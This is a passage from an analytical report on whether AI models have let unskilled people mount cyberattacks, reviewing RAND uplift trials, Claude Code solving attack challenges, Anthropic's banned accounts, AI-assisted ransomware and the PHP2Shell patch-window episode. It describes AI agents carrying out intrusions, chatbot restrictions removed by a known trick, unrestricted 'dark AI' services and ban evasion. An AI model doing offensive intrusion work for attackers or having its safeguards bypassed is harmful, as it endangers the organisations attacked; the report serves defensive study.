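Between the two studies, exploit kits became popular and then declined, Mirai's code became public, and ransomware services began to spread. If losses had grown in proportion to the number of people who could obtain an attack tool, the last row would probably have changed.

However, the figures are too rough to settle the matter. In 2012 Anderson and colleagues were confident only that their estimates were the right order of magnitude, and often that they were within a factor of two. A fourfold increase, from 20 cents to 80, would still count as "tens of cents". They also warned that the trade in criminal tools and services added little to the total directly but had enabled significant growth in other crimes. Some of the harm from rented tools may therefore be counted under payment fraud.

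The supply of tools is also hard to measure. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of anonymous online markets, notes that researchers have documented examples of commoditization but understand much less about it overall.

Individual crimes followed different trends. Payment fraud more than doubled in value between the studies but fell slightly as a share of all payments. Fake antivirus software almost disappeared. One of the fastest-growing crimes was business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending them money, for example by posing as its chief executive. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $226 million in 2014 to $1.3 billion in 2018, according to figures Clayton cites. Better reporting may explain some of that increase. The crime relies heavily on deception, so cheaper hacking tools are unlikely to explain most of the rest.

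There seems to be no comparable estimate of total losses since 2019. Surveys of victims don't fill the gap, because their questions differ and their results vary widely. Of the surveys Clayton lists, one covering six European countries found losses of about €10 per person per year, and one in Australia suggested hundreds of dollars. Riek, Böhme and colleagues, in *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime*, also describe reliable estimates as rare.

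Later ransomware figures give a partial update. The $820 million in ransoms that Chainalysis traced for 2025 comes to about 10 cents per person worldwide, which would have been ordinary in 2012. But the attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone did economic damage equal to about £27 per person in Britain. That estimate covers more than direct losses, so it doesn't belong in the table's last row, but it does suggest that damage can grow greatly while criminals' income remains modest.

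### Why attackers are hard to count

Counting attackers would show more directly whether tools had brought in new people, but most published counts measure something else. In 2012 Anderson and colleagues wrote that published statistics persistently overstated the number of distinct attackers, because a few gangs were behind many incidents. As a result, some police forces thought the problem too large and scattered to tackle, when arresting a small number of people might have done more good than telling the public to buy antivirus software.

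Technical records can mislead in the same way. Internet providers often give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one machine can look like several. Dutch police took down a botnet called Bredolab that had supposedly infected 30 million machines, but the evidence suggests the number was about 3 million.

The division of labour also makes it hard to define who counts as an attacker. A booter attack may involve a customer, the site's owner, a server manager and a second booter that supplies the traffic. Counting only the customer leaves out everyone who made the attack possible, but counting all four makes a single attack look like the work of many attackers. Forum activity is also becoming less reliable as evidence. Hughes and colleagues found members using AI to write low-quality posts that make them look knowledgeable.

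### Which limits could AI loosen?

Hughes and colleagues argue that programming is a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime and that success depends more on organisation. If so, AI might help criminals most with ordinary office work. Cybercrime is still divided along language lines, and better translation could let criminals recruit partners and deceive victims in other countries. AI could also answer their customers' questions and maintain their servers.

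Boredom may be the limit most exposed to AI, because it comes partly from a lack of skill. Collier and colleagues found that criminals had generally not automated their repetitive work because many of them didn't know how. They recommended repeated takedowns partly because the tedium of rebuilding a site may persuade its staff to quit. If AI does the rebuilding, takedowns become somewhat less effective.

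Negotiation with ransomware victims also seems suited to automation, since it is written and fairly predictable. LockBit needed more than a hundred affiliates for this work, and software could handle many more negotiations than they did. But persuasion is of limited use against a company that has good backups and has decided not to pay.

AI could reduce criminals' need to trust partners who might cheat them, by making those partners unnecessary. Hughes and colleagues imagine a "crime-gang-in-a-box", in which one person uses AI agents to do the work that several specialised groups do now. Criminals who still need partners may find it harder to know whom to trust, because AI also makes a convincing reputation easier to fake.

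Hughes and colleagues found little sign of such a transformation when they studied almost 98,000 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They found no good scripts for automating a criminal business being shared. AI was having the most effect in areas that were already highly automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results. Criminals who had automated their work successfully might have kept quiet about it, and the data end too early to cover the AI agents of 2026.

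The difficulty of moving money is harder for AI to remove. AI can help a criminal write to a bank or forge a document, so it may weaken checks that rely on a plausible letter or a photograph of a passport. But because a bank controls the payment, it can still delay an unusual transfer or freeze an account, however skilled the criminal is. This protection is only as strong as the least careful institution the criminal can use.

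Saturation would remain as well, since AI does not create more gamers who want to rent a booter.

### Attackers who don't need an income

Most of these limits make crime less profitable, which doesn't stop an attacker who only wants to cause damage. That attacker has no money to launder and no customers to support. Saturation matters less too, because a hospital that loses its records suffers whether or not the attacker has rivals.

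State attackers have already shown how much harm is possible without a business. NotPetya, a self-spreading program that state actors released in 2017, disrupted companies around the world. Clayton put the combined losses from NotPetya and WannaCry at perhaps $1–2 billion, while warning that such figures are unreliable. (The chipmaker TSMC first reported losses of $255 million and later reduced them to $84 million.)

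Profit-seeking criminals also have a reason for restraint that destructive attackers lack. Anderson and colleagues point out that fraudsters try not to provoke the police, whereas terrorists try to be as conspicuous as they can. Sellers impose some of this caution on their customers. One booter in Collier and colleagues' study, for example, prohibited attacks on schools. Such rules are often self-serving, and LockBit only pretended to enforce its own, but some sellers do enforce them. The administrator of an online drug market expelled people who sold fentanyl.

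The objection applies best to attackers who can work alone. NotPetya came from a state, which could pay for experts and didn't have to fear arrest by its own police. Most booter customers also wanted to disrupt somebody rather than earn money, but they depended on a business that needed servers, staff and payments. The limits on that business and its owner's rules therefore restricted them too. If they can do the supplier's work with an AI system they control, they escape both. They would still need access to the target and a willingness to risk prison.

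## Has AI let unskilled people carry out attacks they could not before?

An attacker can do without a skilled supplier only if AI makes up for the supplier's skill. The most direct test is to give two groups of unskilled people the same tasks and let only one group use AI. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, meaning how much the tool improves what people can do.

### A randomised trial

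The research institute RAND ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, took part between September 2025 and January 2026. They tried to break into computers set up for the trial, and half of them could use AI. The challenges included three complete attacks, each with several linked stages.

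The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models.

On the complete attacks, AI generally made no statistically significant difference at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

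An 18-point rise would matter a great deal if it were real, but a trial of this size can't measure such an effect precisely. Suppose, for illustration, that half the participants were novices, so that about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. If 59% of the first group finished and 41% of the second, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 39 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 39) ≈ 0.22

The margin of error is 22 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a 4-point fall to a 40-point rise. The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is even less certain, because it rests on a 13-point gap between two estimates. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error for that gap would be about 31 points.

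AI may still have made a difference for the easiest attack, even though the result wasn't significant. The result for the harder attacks is firmer despite the small sample. If nearly everyone with AI still failed, AI can't have helped many people succeed.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave novices some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. Motivation could be important, because many people who ran booters or botnets gave up out of boredom.

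Novices who completed a challenge also did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either, and they compare only the people who finished. If AI helped some slower people to finish at all, the figures would understate how much time it saved. (Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request at least once, which slowed some of them down.)

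### The same challenges with newer tools

Soon after the trial, RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models carry out computing tasks themselves instead of only giving advice. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, whereas people in the trial had been given eight hours. The total cost was less than $20.

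The researchers gave Claude Code instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck. They conclude that it is reasonable to assume novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

Researchers who already knew the challenges ran the tests and no novices took part, so this was not a second trial. A beginner would also have to install the program, choose a target and recognise whether the attack had worked. Nobody was defending the target computers. One model used progress that an earlier model had made on the same target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than they would have been from a fresh start.

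Even so, the follow-up is strong evidence that the trial's main result is out of date. Almost everyone using 2025 chatbots had failed to carry out these attacks, but by April 2026 a product that anyone could buy was able to do so. The fact that experts typed the instructions matters less if writing them took no expertise.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tested longer attacks, including one with 32 steps against a simulated company network. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power the models used added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. To some extent, an attacker can now buy ability by paying for more computing power, as the criminals who stole Uber's data did by hiring a programmer.

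### What criminals told each other

Tests like these measure what people or programs can do, which may differ from what criminals do. Hughes and colleagues studied underground forums and found little sign that AI was transforming cybercrime as a business. They also looked for beginners whom AI had turned into attackers.

They searched a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for AI-related words and kept only discussions begun since around the time ChatGPT came out, which left almost 98,000 threads. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

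Many beginners asked for free access to "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without restrictions. But the researchers found no significant evidence of a beginner using one successfully, either to learn or to build a working tool. People who said they had developed one of these products admitted that anybody could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick to remove its restrictions.

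Most of the people who benefited already knew how to program. They used ordinary AI products to save time on routine code, often for their jobs or hobbies, and several warned that users must know enough to notice when the code is wrong. The researchers found no credible accounts of AI discovering new vulnerabilities or meaningfully improving malware.

Beginners also needed AI less because forums supplied working attack scripts, free or for sale. These scripts had already removed much of the barrier that AI was supposed to remove. Hughes and colleagues add that newcomers value hacker communities for company and identity as well as knowledge, and a chatbot can't easily replace the company or the identity.

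Hughes and colleagues doubt that successful users all kept quiet, because somebody would probably have advertised a working method for the prestige and sales. They did see plenty of such posts about spam websites and romance fraud, where AI was making a difference. Their argument is reasonable for established forum members but weaker for complete outsiders, who have little reason to join a forum and ask for help if they can get an AI agent to do all the work.

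The study also gives no reliable count of how many beginners AI helped. The researchers used an AI model to sort the threads by topic, and it labelled 106 as accounts of AI helping someone overcome a barrier. When they checked, its specific labels were almost always wrong, so they didn't use that number.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

An AI company can see what its customers ask for, including customers who never post on a forum. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

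The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Most users wanted help preparing attacks, and 560 of the 832 used AI to write malware. Only 54 used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into, but those accounts had higher risk scores on average. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skill users were applying AI to live operations by the end of the period.

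To see how much skill mattered, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) compared technical sophistication with the rest of its score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared is about 0.08). The least skilled users used about 16 attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

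Anthropic takes this to mean that AI now does technical work for people who could not have done it themselves. That may be right, but skilled attackers may also ask for less help because they can do more of the work alone. The score also includes things like intent, which never depended much on skill. Without comparable figures for attackers who didn't use AI, we can't tell whether the correlation has fallen, or by how much.

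The score doesn't measure successful attacks, either. Guru and colleagues add the components instead of multiplying them, so an account can score high even when there is no known victim. This makes sense for a company deciding which users to investigate, but it means the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% reflects more worrying behaviour and not necessarily more harm.

Some of the rise may come from how Anthropic found and chose the accounts. It included only those with enough detail to analyse, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The sample had about 0.50 riskier accounts per low-risk account in the first half of the year and about 1.28 in the second half. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large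 change in one year, so better detection probably explains only part of the rise.

Better models could explain another part, since the model's contribution counts towards the score. In that case the same people were getting more help, which is a real increase in ability but would not mean that there were more attackers. A higher share of risky accounts in a selected sample doesn't establish Anthropic's claim that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing.

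### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Investigators have described several such attacks in detail, but they can seldom say what the attacker could have done without AI. Anthropic reported in 2025 that somebody had used Claude Code to take valuable data from several organisations at once. The insurer Chubb, summarising the case for its customers, said the tool had also lowered the technical barrier by developing custom malware.

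In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored spying operation in which Claude Code did most of the work and people intervened only at a few key moments. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Guru and colleagues gave their account the maximum score of 100. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that such attempts often fail. Either way, the attackers had built the system that let the model link the stages of an attack, so they were hardly beginners. AI seems to have let a capable group attack more targets with less labour.

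The clearest example of an unskilled attacker comes from *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. In February 2026, a person with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. They reportedly got into several devices with passwords stolen in past incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so this kind of attack was not difficult. AI may have helped mainly by letting the attacker attempt it on a larger scale than they could have alone.

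In September 2026, an affiliate of the ransomware service 3AM carried out a more complicated attack on schools in Britain, breaking into one and then reaching others connected to it. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an analysis for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu concludes that a person ran some parts of the attack and that an AI model probably ran others.

The best evidence that the attacker used a model is the timing. After a failure, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite. A person would probably take longer over a complete rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which fits a person deciding what to do next and leaving the retries to a model. The commands also contained mistakes typical of a model working from memory.

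Baciu treats this as an interpretation, because Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's own computer. Bitdefender doesn't know which model the attacker used, or whether a person was copying text back and forth. It also doesn't say how skilled the affiliate was, and the attack used techniques that defenders already knew. The skill of the man accused of attacking South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 is also uncertain.

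Bob McArdle, who directs cybercrime research at the security company TrendAI, said in November 2026 that ransomware groups had so far used AI mainly to work faster. *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years* (Coker, 2026) reports that some groups let chatbots handle the opening stages of negotiations. McArdle thinks an AI framework called Artex is now making it easier for newcomers to break into networks, and he expects more ransomware groups in 2027. The number of groups was already rising, so a further increase would not by itself show that he is right about Artex.

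### Where the 84% figure comes from

In October 2026, CBS News reported a much-repeated statistic under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, but the article's first sentence gives the figure as 84% of surveyed victims.

The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* by Semperis, a company that sells security for login and identity systems. The survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026). The number of victims differs from the number of attacks, because 69% of the organisations had been hit more than once in a year.

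Semperis says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents had experienced an AI-based ransomware attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI systems. The 84% may simply be the sum of these two figures. If so, more than half of it concerns attacks on the victims' AI, which attackers can carry out without using AI themselves.

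Even the 40% figure is a matter of opinion, because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a deceptive email. Bitdefender's investigators had a detailed record of the commands used against the schools and could still only infer that a model had been involved. They also said the attack was the first hybrid attack of this kind they had investigated, which would be surprising if AI were running a large share of ransomware attacks.

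Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* reports a similar survey by the security company Proofpoint, in which 65% of organisations hit by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective, for example through more convincing phishing emails. Both surveys are good evidence that security staff believe attackers are using AI. Neither measured how many of the attackers would have been unable to attack without AI, so the 84% figure does not show that AI has brought in unskilled people.

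### Why the findings differ

The studies looked at different people, using different tools, and counted different things:

| Study | Period | People | Main way of using AI | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | September 2025 to January 2026 | Novices and technical participants | Chatbots | Completed challenges |
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025 | Members of underground forums | Mostly chatbots and coding assistants | What people said about AI |
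| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Users banned by Anthropic | Mostly Claude Code | Risk scores |
| Sperisen and colleagues | Spring 2026 | Researchers | Claude Code | Completed challenges |

RAND's two studies are the easiest to compare because they used the same challenges. Between the first study and the second, the models improved and the AI went from advising a person to doing the work itself. We can't tell how much each change contributed, but together they turned near-total failure on the harder challenges into complete success. A study's date and the type of tool it tested can therefore matter more than anything else about it.

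They also help explain why Anthropic's findings are more alarming than those from the forums. About 80% of the banned accounts had used Claude Code, while most of the forum discussions were about tools that produced text or code for a person to use. Everyone in Anthropic's sample had also done enough with AI to get banned, whereas a study of forum members will include many who tried a chatbot once and gave up.

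Definitions account for further differences. Baciu distinguishes attacks where AI writes the malware, attacks where it helps human engineers build their tools, and attacks where it operates inside the victim's network. A survey that counts any use of AI will include all of these and more. Only AI operating inside the network comes close to replacing a skilled intruder, and attacks of that kind are probably still the rarest.

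The evidence suggests that AI did little before 2026 to turn novices into capable attackers. Since then, novices have been able to buy tools that probably could, but there is much less evidence that many have done so. Most of the well-documented attacks involve people who were already capable or whose skill is unknown, and in the February 2026 case, an unskilled person succeeded only against very weak defences.

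That could be because the tools are so new, or because investigators rarely learn who an attacker was. Lack of skill also may not have been stopping many of the people who wanted to attack. Booters already let would-be vandals launch attacks without skill, and ransomware services accepted almost anyone with a few hundred dollars. If so, AI may expand what each attacker can do more than it increases the number of attackers.

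### How an AI model differs from an exploit kit

Exploit kits also let unskilled people attack computers, and browser makers eventually defeated them by removing the weaknesses they relied on. AI may be harder to defeat that way because an AI agent can read an error message and attempt something different, as the attacker's software seems to have done in the British schools. A kit had a fixed list of exploits, so an up-to-date browser could stop it.

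Defenders can still stop an agent. Repeated attempts give them more chances to notice it, and it may do things that stand out. Baciu points out that one of the changes made to the schools' networks was of a rare kind, so defenders could easily set up an alert for it.

The two tools also suit different attacks. A Blackhole customer paid up to $500 a month and needed thousands of visitors, because most attempts to infect them failed. RAND's researchers spent less than $20 on attacks that each targeted a particular system. Kits made mass attacks cheap, and agents could do the same for some targeted attacks. RAND's figure covers only the technical work, and a criminal would still have to find a victim worth attacking and collect the money.

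A kit's author tested the exploits before customers used them. A model can produce code that doesn't work, and a beginner may not know why. Some forum members said they were reluctant to use AI-written attacks without a lot of testing. Faulty code is less of an obstacle when an agent runs its own code and corrects the mistakes. The agent can also help with problems that a kit's customers would have taken to the seller, such as how to install the software.

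AI can also teach its users. The novices in RAND's trial seem to have picked up some basic skills, whereas somebody could rent a kit for years without learning anything about browsers. A few of the script kiddies of the 1990s started with other people's tools and became experts, and AI might shorten that path. Some forum members feared the opposite, and one warned that relying on AI for code quickly erodes a programmer's skills. If an AI company closed their accounts, attackers who had learned from the model would keep some of their ability, while those who had left everything to an agent would lose most of it.

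An AI company can close accounts much more easily than the police can shut down an exploit kit. The police had to identify the people behind Angler before they could arrest them, and those people had good reason to hide. An AI company operates openly and can watch for misuse, as Anthropic did when it banned the 832 accounts. But banned users can try another company or come back under another name. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots, and requests for help evading bans.

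Other sellers offer access to models whose restrictions they have removed. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that 212 such services depended on eight underlying ones. Booters had a similar structure, with a few suppliers behind many sites. Acting against a few suppliers could therefore affect many attackers who rent AI in this way, at least until they find replacements.

None of this works against an open-weight model that attackers run on their own computers. Like Mirai's published code, such a model has no operator to arrest. But attackers could use a capable model in many more ways than Mirai, which could only take over insecure devices and flood targets with traffic.

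Hughes and colleagues describe such models as slower and generally far less useful than mainstream commercial ones, and say they need significant computing resources. Those drawbacks probably kept many beginners away. However, once an open-weight model can carry out a particular attack, every downloaded copy can do the same until defenders fix the weaknesses that attack uses.

Some unskilled attackers may benefit from AI without using it themselves. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which someone had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products and report the results. If people like that sell what they develop, their customers can be as unskilled as Blackhole's were.

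## Does the delay between a patch and an attack still protect anyone?

A patch removes a flaw from the computers that receive it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw, by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then in more danger than before its release.

The patch window is the time between the publication of a flaw or its patch and the first attacks that use the flaw. Organisations use this time to test the patch, in case it breaks something, and install it. Turning a known flaw into a reliable exploit used to take scarce experts days or weeks. Most of that labour is expert thought, so a capable AI model could do much of it.

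### Practices that rely on the delay

Since 2003, Microsoft has released most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so that customers can plan ahead and test many changes together. The schedule assumes that a flaw can usually wait up to a month for its patch because no attacker knows about it, and that customers then have time to test the patch before attacks begin.

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline for disclosing it publicly, so the maker can't ignore the report indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has allowed makers 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 days to install it before publishing the technical details.

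The 90 days are safe only if no attacker finds the same flaw in the meantime. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding it each month, there is about a 97% chance that they won't find it within three months. If their monthly chance is 20%, that falls to about 51%. The extra 30 days help less if attackers can learn what they need from the patch itself.

Most organisations can't install every patch at once, so they have to decide which to install first. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has kept a public list of exploited vulnerabilities since 2021. It adds a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack and users can do something about it, and federal civilian agencies must then fix the flaw by a deadline. The list comes too late for the first victims but can protect other organisations if attackers take a while to reach them.

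The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model meant to identify dangerous flaws earlier, estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS is trained on past attacks, so it works best if attackers keep choosing flaws as they did before. They have been very selective, as the work-averse attacker model predicts, but they would have less reason to be if exploits took little effort to develop. Low scores could then be misleading until EPSS had enough data on the new attacks.

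### How fast attackers and defenders have been

The security company Mandiant estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 32 days in 2021–2022 and five days in 2023. The 2023 figure leaves out 15 extreme cases, and including them would raise it to 47 days. It also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

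Among flaws known to have been exploited, the share attacked on or before the day of publication rose from about 24% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, according to the security company VulnCheck. These flaws had no patch window. The figure excludes the great majority of flaws, which are not known to have been attacked.

Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in firewalls and other devices that connect their networks to the internet. They fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year. If the median covers only completed repairs, the typical delay was longer. Such data is also unlikely to include devices that nobody checks for missing patches.

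A rough comparison helps show what these numbers imply:

days exposed = days taken to patch − days until the first attack

An organisation that patches in 32 days would have been safe when attacks took 63 days, and just about safe when they took 32. When attacks take five days, it is exposed for 27 days, and cutting the five days to one would add only four more. If Mandiant's figures are roughly right, slow organisations had lost most of this protection by 2023, before AI models were any good at writing difficult exploits.

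However, a particular organisation may be attacked long after the first victim. The first attackers may be a skilled group with one target in mind, and less skilled criminals may follow weeks later or not at all. None of these datasets measures the delay between the first attack and later ones, which matters more to most organisations.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker who starts from a patch has to exploit a flaw but doesn't have to find one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and assesses these two abilities separately. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

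Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of test tasks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Several of the tests gave the model a description of a known flaw and required it to exploit that flaw, much as an attacker would after studying a patch. But one of the largest tests switched off protections that real computers normally have.

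The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In April 2026, 21 major organisations published 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they published 262% more. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer program that had already been heavily audited and scanned by other AI tools.

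Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is probably better at finding flaws because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. The exploitation result matters more for the patch window, because attackers can already use the patch to locate the flaw.

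### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server.

PHP's developers had noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). They suspected that an attack might be possible but couldn't find a way to carry one out. Every repair they considered would have caused other problems, and they spent months unable to choose. During that time, PHP's users were in effect relying on attackers not finding a way either. The Foundation, which funds much of the work on PHP, calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision process and lack of resources, but says that the lack of a known attack also contributed.

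Researchers at the security company Wiz wrote that exploiting the flaws had been "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" until AI models made it much easier (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated a working attack to the PHP team. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Wiz did so on 24 August.

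Three reports of the same flaw within two weeks are a bad sign for disclosure deadlines, because attackers with similar tools might find it just as quickly. The coincidence is a little less surprising because Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme.

The defenders then tried to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw |
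| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' reference numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |
| 26 October | Reports confirm successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers |

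The leak on 20 October revealed no technical details, but the team couldn't release the patches at once. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the organisations that distribute PHP were still preparing their own versions, and many users would have had no easy way to update. One distributor, Chainguard, released the fix more than six hours early. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who worked with PHP's security team, says that anyone can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before. Giving one distributor's customers the fix a few hours early therefore puts everyone else at greater risk than it used to.

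Attackers responded quickly. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day, according to figures quoted in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the operators of a Mirai botnet had joined in by 23 October.

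Few of these attempts seem to have worked. On 26 October SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described 35 successful attacks on decoys that a researcher had set up to favour the attacker. There were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later.

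### Why was there no wave of break-ins?

The first known attempt to exploit the PHP flaws came four days before the patches, a patch window of minus four days. Yet there was little known harm, so the time from patch to first attempt can be a poor guide to how well the delay protects people.

One reason is that the flaws were hard to exploit. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said it had expected attackers to move much faster. A researcher at the security start-up Tolmo said his team had built an exploit in less than a day, but an exploit that works on one server may fail on others with different settings. Dusch checked some of the exploits people were showing off on social media and found that several worked only on a modified copy of PHP.

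This difficulty may not have lasted long. By 26 October the security firm Trail of Bits had an unpublished exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers under realistic conditions. If he was right, a capable team could overcome the difficulty within days of the patch, and unpatched servers were protected only as long as no such team was hostile.

Preparation also helped. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts before the announcement, and Cloudflare and similar companies prepared filters to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the largely successful secrecy but thinks defenders were also lucky that the flaws were so difficult. We can't tell how many break-ins were prevented by the secrecy and how many by the difficulty of the flaws. Amazon also recorded an attempt four days early, which suggests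 that somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, because an attacker who got in quietly could wait months before using the access. SC Media UK quotes a security executive who expected new kinds of attack on PHP to keep appearing for many months.

### What hurrying costs

Some organisations protected themselves by going offline. TVP World's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) describes emergency shutdowns of banking, airline, rail, tax and government services. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* also lists the Internet Archive among the sites affected.

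Six weeks later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle this, because the precautions may have helped prevent them. But the shutdowns caused definite harm to avoid harm that might not have happened, and organisations can't do that every month.

They may have to deal with far more patches, though. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in September 2026, about ten times its normal monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October, according to Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. October's batch alone was larger than the total for the whole of 2020, the previous record year. Microsoft credits AI models with finding so many. November's batch contained 1,235, Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, reports. (The headline calls this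 a record, although October's batch was larger by Krebs's count.)

Only one of the 1,400 flaws in October was already under attack. A company that follows CISA's list would have fixed that one first and could have taken longer to fix the rest. Waiting is sensible if attackers leave the other flaws unused for weeks, but riskier if they can write exploits for many of them at once.

Installing updates in a hurry can also cause failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. The update was meant to help detect new attacks, not patch a flaw, but a faulty patch installed everywhere at once could do similar damage. Organisations that skip testing so they can patch before an attack take on more of this risk.

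A rushed fix may also be incomplete. On 19 November PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Haste may not be the cause, since the team had been working on the problem for ten weeks. The same mistake could occur in many parts of the code, and Dusch said that missing a single place would mean another release.

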